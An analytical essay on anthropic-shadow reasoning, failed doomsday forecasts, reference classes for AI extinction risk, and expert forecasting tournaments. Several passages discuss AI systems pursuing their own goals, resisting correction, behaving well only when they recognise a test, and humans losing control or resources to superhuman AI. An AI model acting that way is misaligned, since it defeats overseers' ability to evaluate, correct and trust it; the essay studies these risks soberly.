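Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. They set P, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 per million years and Q, the chance that people survive it, at 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would escape an eruption over a million years and 500 would have one, after which 50 would still have people. So 550 planets would have people, and only 50 of those, about 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 50 percent, 5.5 times as high. They call this ratio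 the "overconfidence parameter".

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Survivors with one in their past, if P = 0.5 | True chance divided by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 1 |
| 0.9 | 47 percent | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 33 percent | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 percent | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 percent | 50.5 |
| 0 | None | No limit |

The bias from looking only at a record that survivors can see vanishes as Q, the probability that humanity survives a disaster, approaches 1. It therefore doesn't affect the record of famine forecasts. Even Ehrlich's 1970 remark that only 1.5 billion people might be left by 1985 allowed for many survivors. If the famines had come, or the copper had run out, everyone alive would know, so nobody can excuse those forecasts by saying that survivors see a biased sample. The effect is also small for a nuclear war that humanity would probably survive, and it becomes large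 only for disasters that would kill nearly everyone nearly every time.

Ćirković and colleagues limited the claim further, to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, and only when scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere does not have this problem, so astronomers who know which stars are nearby can say that a collision with one is very unlikely, whatever has happened to Earth. The paper set human-made dangers apart because the deep past seldom contains statistics about them.

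As a possible illustration, the paper plots known craters by size and age, and none are both large and recent. If a body 100 kilometres across had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. But large impacts are so rare that such a short period would probably contain none anyway, so the absence of these craters is weak evidence for the effect.

"Anthropic Shadow" draws the extreme conclusion that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for a disaster that nobody could survive. If that is right, the failure of every past warning of human extinction is no evidence that extinction is unlikely.

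### The argument over failed doomsayers

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post, responds to Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world, or its transformation by superhuman beings, and have always been wrong as far as anyone knows. The post argues that people can notice a failed prophecy only if they survive the appointed day. It concludes that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting the end of the world.

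A commenter called Toby objected with an example that involves no deaths. Suppose people each flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads there is some chance that they paint their blue tile red. Those whose tiles are still blue at the end will have flipped fewer heads, on average, than the coin's bias would suggest. Yet each of them can still best estimate the bias by counting heads and ignoring the tile. Toby asked why being alive should differ from having a blue tile.

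The post's author replied with another example, in which an assassin kills everyone who is about to get more heads than average. A survivor who knows about the assassin knows that his own count of heads is likely to be too low. This is right, but only because the assassin chooses his victims using the coin's true average, so the player learns something about the coin from surviving that he did not learn from his count. Eruptions are different, because whether one kills everyone depends on how violent it is, not on how often eruptions happen in the long run.

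The author also argued that a player can see a red tile, whereas the dead see nothing. Toby accepted the difference but saw no reason for it to change the estimate, and nobody in the discussion gave him one. Another commenter doubted that the effect matters much for asteroids and volcanoes, because scientists know of few events that nearly wiped out humanity.

Briggs joined in to say that his main argument had instead been that claims about the danger of AI closely resemble prophecies of a messiah, which he called "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". The author agreed about the resemblance. This part of Briggs's case concerns where the belief comes from, so an appeal to survivors can't answer it. It would be just as strong or weak if no prophecy had ever been tested.

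### Survival as evidence of low risk

The philosopher Teruji Thomas developed the coin argument in full in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic about survivors but says survivors should not correct their estimates for it, because survival is itself evidence that the risk is low.

The economist Philip Trammell offered a simple case in the discussion under Rose's (2024) *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that links to the paper and shares its title. He imagined a world where the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with each equally likely at the start. If people survive three years, the calculation is:

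chance of surviving three years at a risk of 1/2: (1/2)^3 = 0.125

chance of surviving three years at a risk of 1/10: (9/10)^3 = 0.729

probability that the risk is 1/2: 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.729) = 15 percent

Before the first year, the best estimate of the next year's risk was 30 percent, halfway between the two possible risks. After the third, it is 16 percent. Someone who takes survival as given, on the grounds that nobody could have observed anything else, has to replace both chances of surviving the three years, 0.125 and 0.729, with 1. The probabilities of the two possible risks then stay at 50 percent each, and the estimate stays at 30 percent. Neither would change after a thousand years, although hardly any world with a yearly risk of 1/2 would last twenty.

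*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests the same idea with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence of which gun she has, she should not mind switching guns for the next round. But a player who always switches must survive a shot from the dangerous gun, so her chance of living through both rounds is about 1 in 1,000. A player who keeps the same gun has a chance of about 50 percent. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had argued that survival is no evidence, later said he no longer endorsed his argument.

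Will Howard, commenting under Rose's post, raised an objection about decisions, using a game in which a player who draws a red ball from a jar loses at once. Anyone still playing after many rounds has seen no red balls, however dangerous the jar, so he will always conclude that it is safe. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game, because he had overlooked how many more players survive with safe jars. With Trammell's risks and 1,000 players for each kind of jar, three rounds would leave 125 players with the dangerous jar and 729 with the safer one. A survivor who bet that he had the safer jar would be right 85 percent of the time.

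Thomas explains that the factor of 5.5 correctly answers a different question, which is how often survivors should expect to find past eruptions if they already know the true chance. If that chance is 1/2 per period and each eruption leaves a 10 percent chance of survival, they should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods, which is 1/2 divided by 5.5. In reality, survivors know how often they found eruptions and want to learn the true chance. The example of an Earth that has survived eleven periods with one eruption shows why the two questions have different answers.

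| Evidence | Probability if the true chance is 1/2 | Probability if the true chance is 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14 percent | 39 percent | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that they survived | 39 percent | 10 percent | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05 percent | 3.9 percent | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The argument for the shadow uses only the second row. The first and second rows together favour the eruption rate that people observe. Once survivors have counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about the rate, because the chance of living through one eruption is 10 percent whichever rate is true.

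Thomas accepts that survivorship bias exists. He describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100. Earth's case looks closer to the second example, because people did not pick Earth from a list of planets that had survived. Whether it is closer depends on what people should assume about their own existence.

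### Which observers to count

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars with no risk of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, so she could have found that a past eruption had killed everyone there. She finds instead that people have survived for a very long time, and she reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about eruptions and survival. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why this should affect his estimate.

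Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from some group of observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person treats herself as a random member of a group of observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is evidence for a world with many observers. If there is only one planet, both assumptions imply that survival is evidence of low risk. If there are many planets, they can lead to different conclusions.

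For example, imagine 1,000 planets that all face the same yearly risk, with one observer per planet per year and no history longer than four years. At a risk of 1/2, the number of observers falls from 1,000 in the first year to 500, 250 and then 125. At a risk of 1/10, it falls from 1,000 to 900, 810 and 729. An observer who finds herself in the fourth year could reason in several ways:

| Assumption | What she compares | Probability that the risk is 1/2 |
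|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 125 fourth-year observers against 729 | 15 percent |
| Self-sampling from all observers | 125 out of 1,875 against 729 out of 3,439 | 24 percent |
| Self-sampling from fourth-year observers only | Certainty against certainty | 50 percent |

Only the last assumption makes survival worthless as evidence. With 1,000 planets, some will almost certainly reach the fourth year even at the higher risk, and an observer who counts only people in that year is certain to be one of them. Crisford concludes that the shadow arises only if there are many inhabited planets and the observer counts only this narrow group.

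In the discussion under Rose's post, Trammell explained a result similar to the 24 percent figure by the doomsday argument, which holds that people are more likely to find themselves early in history if history is short. An observer who samples from everyone should already put the probability of the higher risk at 65 percent in the first year, before she has survived anything, and each year she survives lowers it. The 24 percent figure can look like a weaker version of the shadow, which is how the researcher Lukas Finnveden first described the similar result, but he found Trammell's explanation convincing.

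Counting only observers at the same point in history is hard to justify, and even "the same point" is hard to define. Crisford asks whether it should mean 4.5 billion years into a planet's existence, 3.7 billion years into the history of life, or 100,000 years after the first language. He also points out that the anthropic shadow fails a test set by Nick Bostrom, one of its inventors. Bostrom had written in his book *Anthropic Bias* that anthropic reasoning is respectable only if its conclusions do not depend much on which observers one counts, and he rejected the doomsday argument for failing this test.

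Thomas relies on the simpler principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50 percent chance of heads should expect heads with 50 percent confidence, without first working out how many people will exist if it lands heads. He admits that this will be controversial. No measurement can settle the matter, since all sides accept the same facts about volcanoes. Scott Alexander, who took part in the discussion, concluded that the shadow is not obviously true but might hold for someone willing to accept strange assumptions about observers. Trammell thought even this conceded too much, because as far as he knew nobody had argued for the assumption the shadow needs.

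Critics of the anthropic shadow have the better case. Their opponents have to adopt an unusual rule about observers solely to avoid learning from survival, and in the roulette game taking survival as given gets people killed. Failed warnings of extinction therefore count as evidence, even though nobody would have been left to record a correct one. In 1963 Bertrand Russell gave odds of three to one against humanity's surviving the century. Suppose a reader at the time thought it equally likely that Russell's figure was right and that there was no danger. Once humanity had survived the century, that reader should have lowered the probability that Russell was right from 50 percent to 20 percent. If Russell had instead put the risk at 1 percent, the same calculation would have lowered that probability only to 49.7 percent. The dispute about observers therefore matters a great deal for judging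 confident predictions of extinction but very little for judging warnings of small risks.

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) thinks the anthropic shadow reduces Earth's likely habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe is long overdue and that "unexpectedly small human actions", such as warming the climate, could set it off. But if survival is evidence of low risk, it is also evidence that Earth is fairly stable. And a catastrophe can be overdue only if its causes build up over time, like strain in a geological fault.

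### Cosmic disasters and human-made ones

Physicists had a practical reason to care about this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, because some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its kind. They might also trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here.

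In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argued that Earth's survival does not show that black holes or strangelets rarely destroy planets and stars, because people would find the Earth still here however often this happened. They looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival. The other planets from Mercury to Neptune have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. If such disasters were common, those planets and stars would not all still be there.

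The effects of vacuum decay would arrive at the same moment as the light from it, so Tegmark and Bostrom needed another way to estimate how often such disasters happen. They used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If t is the average time between disasters in a region of space, the chance that the region lasts until time x is e^(−x/t). With an average of 1 billion years, a region is about 55 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9 billion, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. With an average of 10 billion years, it is only about 1.5 times as likely, so it would not be unusual to live on a planet that formed as late as Earth.

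They combined this formula with a model of when habitable planets form. Earth's late formation rules out an average interval between such disasters shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence, and one shorter than 1.1 billion years at 99.9 percent. The risk of a natural disaster of this kind is therefore at most about one in a billion per year. The Brookhaven safety report estimated that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. On that basis, the yearly risk from colliders is below one in a trillion.

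Thomas thinks this indirect method was unnecessary. If survival counts as evidence, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an average interval between such disasters shorter than 4.5 billion years. This is more reassuring than the earlier bound of 2.5 billion. Both sides agree that the danger is tiny, so the conclusion about cosmic disasters doesn't depend on who is right about the anthropic shadow.

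The method does not work for most man-made dangers, as Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledged, naming nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology. It assumes that the rate of disaster does not depend on human activity and has stayed roughly constant for billions of years. Colliders are an exception only because cosmic rays were causing the same kind of collisions long before physicists did. Nuclear arsenals have no natural equivalent, so the age of the Earth and its neighbours is not evidence about the danger they pose.

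Even if the anthropic shadow is rejected, humanity's survival since 1945 is weak evidence that the extinction risk from nuclear weapons is low. Thomas discusses an estimate of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. But people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and surviving that period rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly extinction risk above about 3.7 percent. If the risk had been 1 percent every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026. These calculations also assume a constant risk, although arsenals and political tensions have changed greatly.

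When the record is short, close calls can add to it, because people survive them and can study what happened. The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence about the danger of nuclear war than the fact that 1962 passed without one. But estimating a probability from such a crisis requires judging how close it came to war, and historians still disagree about that.

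## Which past cases AI risk should be compared with

AI has never killed most of humanity or come close to it, so nobody can estimate that danger from AI's record. People instead estimate it from cases that seem similar. Optimists usually choose failed prophecies of doom. Other writers have chosen new technologies, animals that died out when people arrived, or dangers that a technology's own makers warned about. These choices lead to very different estimates.

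### AI among the failed prophecies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the frenzied debate that followed. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

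Later that month the political scientist John Mueller replied that such fears are "hardly new". Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls a British statesman who said between the world wars that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War H. G. Wells thought the end of "everything we call life" was close. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world moving toward nuclear war and did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller says the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and finally to AI.

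Mueller's argument is almost purely a base-rate inference, and his list has two common faults: he does not say how he chose the cases, and he includes no warnings that came true. The statesman on the list is Stanley Baldwin, who made his forecast in 1932. The next war began seven years later, and bombers burned whole cities. Civilisation survived, so Baldwin was wrong about the outcome, but he had foreseen a real catastrophe.

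Mueller also adopts a *New York Times* editorial's argument that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". But someone has to persuade society first, so the argument supports people who issue warnings at least as much as it supports Mueller.

He ends by joking that today's alarmists, unlike Morgenthau, give probabilities, so if humanity is still here in ten years they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He has a point, because ten uneventful years would hardly count against them, but this is true of any forecast of an unlikely event. A reader who now gives equal odds to a 10 percent risk over the decade and to no risk should, after those ten years, still give the 10 percent view a probability of 47 percent.

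The computer scientist Ben Recht compares AI forecasts with Ehrlich's book and with World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he argues that computers give prophets of doom "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". He describes climate activists in much the same terms, though with more sympathy. This weakens the comparison, because climate models have projected the warming of the past fifty years fairly well, and exponential curves and simulations appear in good forecasts as well as bad ones.

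Recht bases most of his case on where AI scenarios come from. He says that scenarios like *AI 2027*, a widely read one from 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and humans may lose control, come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, which makes them "design documents, not forecasts". If he is right, AI forecasts differ from Ehrlich's in a way that makes them more likely to come true, because companies are spending trillions of dollars to build the technology, while nobody was trying to cause a famine. Recht accepts this and says people should be scared of what the technologists want, so a reader could agree with his whole essay and end up more worried about AI.

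In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor also concentrates on sources, but he blames the public's appetite for doom as well as the forecasters. He finds that fears of technology destroying civilisation became popular only after the First World War. Since then, he says, they have followed a pattern that begins when intellectuals argue, often correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then describe how this could happen within a decade or two, using much weaker arguments. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without its caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually though nobody has refuted the original argument.

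On this account, the step to check is the leap from saying a catastrophe is possible to saying it will happen soon. Landau-Taylor thinks the experts who make this leap about AI are relying on a shared feeling, which they support with calculations from doubtful assumptions. He concedes that people should judge each prediction on its merits. However, he counts some averted harms as failed prophecies. He credits new technology with cleaning up pollution, but also says that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s. The warnings may well have helped bring about those laws.

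Pessimists Archive narrowed the comparison to two people, Ehrlich and Yudkowsky. One pair can't provide a base rate, but both men were nearly certain and recommended drastic measures because of it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban. Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust coercion that depends on such confidence, but it is only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent.

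### New technologies, displaced species and worried makers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change the economy. *AI is not normal technology* correctly objects that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Slowness alone therefore does not show that electricity is the right comparison. New technologies also include the hydrogen bomb, so comparing AI with them is less reassuring than comparing it only with household inventions.

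A more frightening comparison is with other species. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity's survival could come to depend in the same way on machines more intelligent than people.

Some of the most quoted warnings about AI come from the people who make it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists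 alive, put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent.

Warnings from the people who develop a technology have a mixed record. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, until his colleagues calculated that it would not. In 1974 biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments for fear of creating new diseases, which never appeared. But the atomic scientists who warned in 1945 of a nuclear arms race were right, and so was Alexander Fleming, who warned that year that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria. These four cases are too few to give a base rate, and choosing well-known cases is a poor way to sample, but they show that such warnings sometimes come true.

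The credibility of a maker's warning depends partly on how much the maker stands to lose by giving it. A tobacco company that admits its cigarettes are deadly is believable because the admission hurts sales. An AI executive loses less by warning that his product could end civilisation, because he is also advertising how powerful it is. People who resign, as Coxon and Hinton did, give up more. The science writer Philip Ball distrusts all of them. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. If he is right, their warnings should count for little, but they would still not be evidence that AI is safe.

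AI researchers also disagree about the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In Field's survey of AI experts, those who knew least about the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. The survey doesn't establish whether learning about the subject makes people worry or worried people are more likely to study it.

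### A survey of reference classes

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to quantify several of these comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He used six reference classes to estimate the effects of a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. He derived a chance of human extinction from five of them, but from the sixth, governments and corporations, he derived only a share of resources that such a system might control.

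For each class he gathered several estimates, adjusted them to a fifty-year period, and averaged them in two ways. He gave less weight to estimates that largely repeated others or seemed less informative. Among the classes, he gave the most weight to the species comparison, followed by known extinction threats.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
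| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.06 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.0004 percent |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10 percent | 0.07 percent | 0.14 percent |
| Serious defects in products | Nearly 0 | 59 percent | 2.3 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 percent | 6.3 percent | 3.9 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 67 percent | 6.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
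| All five, weighted | | | 3.8 percent | 0.03 percent |

(A mean can't exceed the highest estimate, so the geometric mean for existing AI systems contains a slip. Freitas-Groff himself considers that class uninformative about extinction.)

The estimate from the species class depends heavily on which animals count as the newly capable species, even when the extinctions counted are the same. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so counting only humans gives an estimate of 50 percent. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so including them lowers the average to about 6 percent. Including all 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.1 percent.

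Inventions have a similar problem. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that people at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he used a relative of Laplace's rule of succession with a different starting assumption. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is:

1 ÷ (2n + 2)

If he grouped similar inventions together, he had about nine, and the formula gives 5 percent. If he counted them separately, he had about eighty, and it gives 0.6 percent.

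None of his classes consists of failed prophecies. After twenty failed warnings, the rule of succession gives a probability of 4.5 percent, more than 800 times his average for known threats. An optimist therefore can't get a tiny estimate of AI risk by counting failed prophecies. The tiny figures in the table come from astronomy and statistics on biological attacks.

Freitas-Groff thinks known threats, such as asteroids, are probably too low a benchmark for AI. A system pursuing a goal might track down survivors, whereas an asteroid has no aim and an accident is unlikely to kill everyone. He adds that the benchmark could instead be too high, because scientists can measure the danger from asteroids but the danger from AI is less well demonstrated.

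The method of averaging matters as much as the choice of class. If one class implies a risk of 10 percent and another implies 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.1 percent. The highest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while very low ones can greatly reduce a geometric mean. In Freitas-Groff's survey, the arithmetic mean across all classes is more than 100 times the geometric mean.

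A geometric mean is reasonable when several people are estimating the same quantity and each makes some error. With AI, people are mostly uncertain about which past cases it resembles, and an arithmetic mean suits that kind of uncertainty better. For example, someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the species comparison is right, and accepts its 6.7 percent, must put the risk at 1.7 percent or more, however safe the other classes look. To get below 0.1 percent, she would have to give the species comparison less than a 1.5 percent chance of being right or reject the 6.7 percent figure, which depends on how many apes are in the class.

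Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff rightly replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. They rule out the view that AI risk is negligible on every reasonable comparison, and most of them give little support to the view that doom is more likely than not. Between those extremes, the estimate depends largely on the choice of class.

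He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that a superhuman AI might control, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. By these comparisons, people are much more likely to lose a large part of their power to AI than to die out, and a count of failed extinction warnings is little evidence about the risk of losing power.

### Whether AI can be an exception

People who fear AI often answer comparisons with past cases by saying that AI is different. *But AI is Different* (2026) argues that this answer makes their warning impossible to refute, because nobody has specified the future system exactly and they can always add whatever difference would answer an objection. If a sceptic says that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for millennia, people who fear AI reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. If a sceptic says that shortages of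 computing hardware will slow AI's progress, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the shortages.

The essay describes the belief that AI is different as a premise that "cannot lose." It argues that this belief is why well-informed people with the same evidence can put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. It adds that philosophical arguments have a poor record of predicting events. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so reasoning about a system that does not exist yet should be even less reliable.

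A commenter that calls itself an autonomous AI agent replies that this doubt applies equally to both sides. If nobody can reason reliably about an unprecedented system, nobody can be confident that it resembles past technologies either. The commenter concludes that people should be very uncertain and therefore cautious, because the stakes are so unequal. The first point is sound. But Ehrlich made much the same argument for coercive population control, and a precaution with serious drawbacks needs better support than uncertainty.

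Another commenter argues that a causal reason can justify an exception. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but nobody could explain how they would, whereas there is a fairly clear account of how AI might. The atomic bomb was such an exception. In the spring of 1945, no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, but the physicists in New Mexico had a good reason to ignore that record, because splitting a kilogram of uranium releases millions of times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. They were also able to test their reasoning that July.

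Anyone who claims that AI is an exception should name a cause that differs and explain how it changes the outcome. The claim that AI may pursue its own goals and resist correction meets this standard when the comparison is with copper or wheat, which have no goals. This claim is also partly testable, because researchers can study whether existing systems behave this way. The claim that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle does not meet the standard, because no obstacle could count as evidence against it.

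### AI and the conditions for correction

It is more useful to ask whether the causes that made earlier forecasts fail would also operate for AI than to ask how closely AI resembles those cases. An earlier section found that people tend to solve problems without disaster when they see early harm, have time to respond, gain by responding and can survive their mistakes. Whether these conditions hold for AI depends on the harm in question.

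| Harm from AI | Visible early harm | Time to respond | Gain from responding | Survivable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty products and false answers | Yes | Usually | Yes, since customers complain or leave | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Yes, once victims notice | Often | Partly, since the victims pay most of the cost | Mostly |
| Loss of control over systems more capable than people | Perhaps, in weaker systems | Disputed | Partly, since a company that slows down may fall behind | Perhaps not |

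Early signs that people are losing control of AI may be hard to read. Freitas-Groff checked a database of AI incidents and found at most a few dozen in which a system had killed anyone, and probably fewer than ten. He considered that too few to extrapolate to anything larger. Researchers can test today's systems for dangerous behaviour, but a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Because copper doesn't react to being measured, a steady copper price is stronger evidence that copper is plentiful than good behaviour is that an AI system is safe.

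The dispute over how much time people will have to correct AI's faults depends partly on whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it will spread slowly, people may have decades, as they did with food and metals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, denies that advanced AI would be slow to spread or that strict limits hold back its progress. On that view, people might have a few years or less.

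AI companies face incentives like those in an open-access fishery. A company that sells an unreliable assistant loses customers, so it has good reason to fix faults that customers notice. But if it delays a powerful system to make it safer, it bears all the losses from the delay, shares the benefit with everyone else and may lose its lead to a rival. The proposal that collects the AI makers' warnings therefore calls for an agreement covering all the relevant companies and governments. Mueller's Cold War example gives some hope for such an agreement, since rival states did restrain a dangerous technology, though they took decades and had some narrow escapes.

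The main disagreement is about whether people could recover from errors. In Landau-Taylor's summary, Yudkowsky believes that engineers must match an AI's goals exactly to human goals on the first try. An optimist can answer that there will be no single first try, because companies release a long series of systems and learn from the failures of each. That answer depends on whether the lessons apply to stronger systems. A repair that works on a system too weak to resist it might not work on a stronger one, and even many successful repairs to weak systems can't fully settle whether it will.

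The history of failed forecasts is therefore good evidence that people will deal with AI's ordinary faults, but much weaker evidence that they would deal with a loss of control, where none of the four conditions clearly holds. If the conditions don't hold, a loss of control would be harder to stop, but no more likely to begin.

### What trained forecasters made of the same evidence

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to judge these dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers next merged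 groups of superforecasters with groups of specialists, who debated again and revised their forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Forecasts that run to 2100 cannot be scored in time to award prizes, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
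|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 percent | 9 percent |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe, six for extinction and eight for extinction caused by AI. Some non-specialists also give the higher figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

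*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither the sceptics nor their opponents had materially changed the other side's views. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the main disagreement about AI was over the outside view, which means starting from past cases rather than the details of the new one. That view draws on failed warnings, but also on the rarity of extinctions and the slow spread of earlier technologies, so the sceptics' low risk estimates do not show how much weight the failed warnings deserve.

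Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that temperament affects these judgments.

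How the question is asked can change estimates by much more than the difference between 3 percent and 0.38 percent. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Forecasters who work with probabilities are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested by how much.

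The institute then brought sceptics and worried forecasters together for longer discussions about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, but the median pair still differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that might narrow this gap, and one of the best they found would be expected to close it by only about 1.2 points. This partly supports the complaint in *But AI is Different* that evidence barely moves these beliefs, though the complaint applies to the sceptics as much as to the worried forecasters.

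By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more badly. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests of AI a probability of 9.7 percent, while specialists had given them 24.6 percent. Faster progress than expected is a reason to distrust forecasts that dangerous AI is far off, though it does not show that such AI would turn against people.

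The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. None of the correlations was statistically significant, so neither side can claim that the more accurate forecasters share its view.

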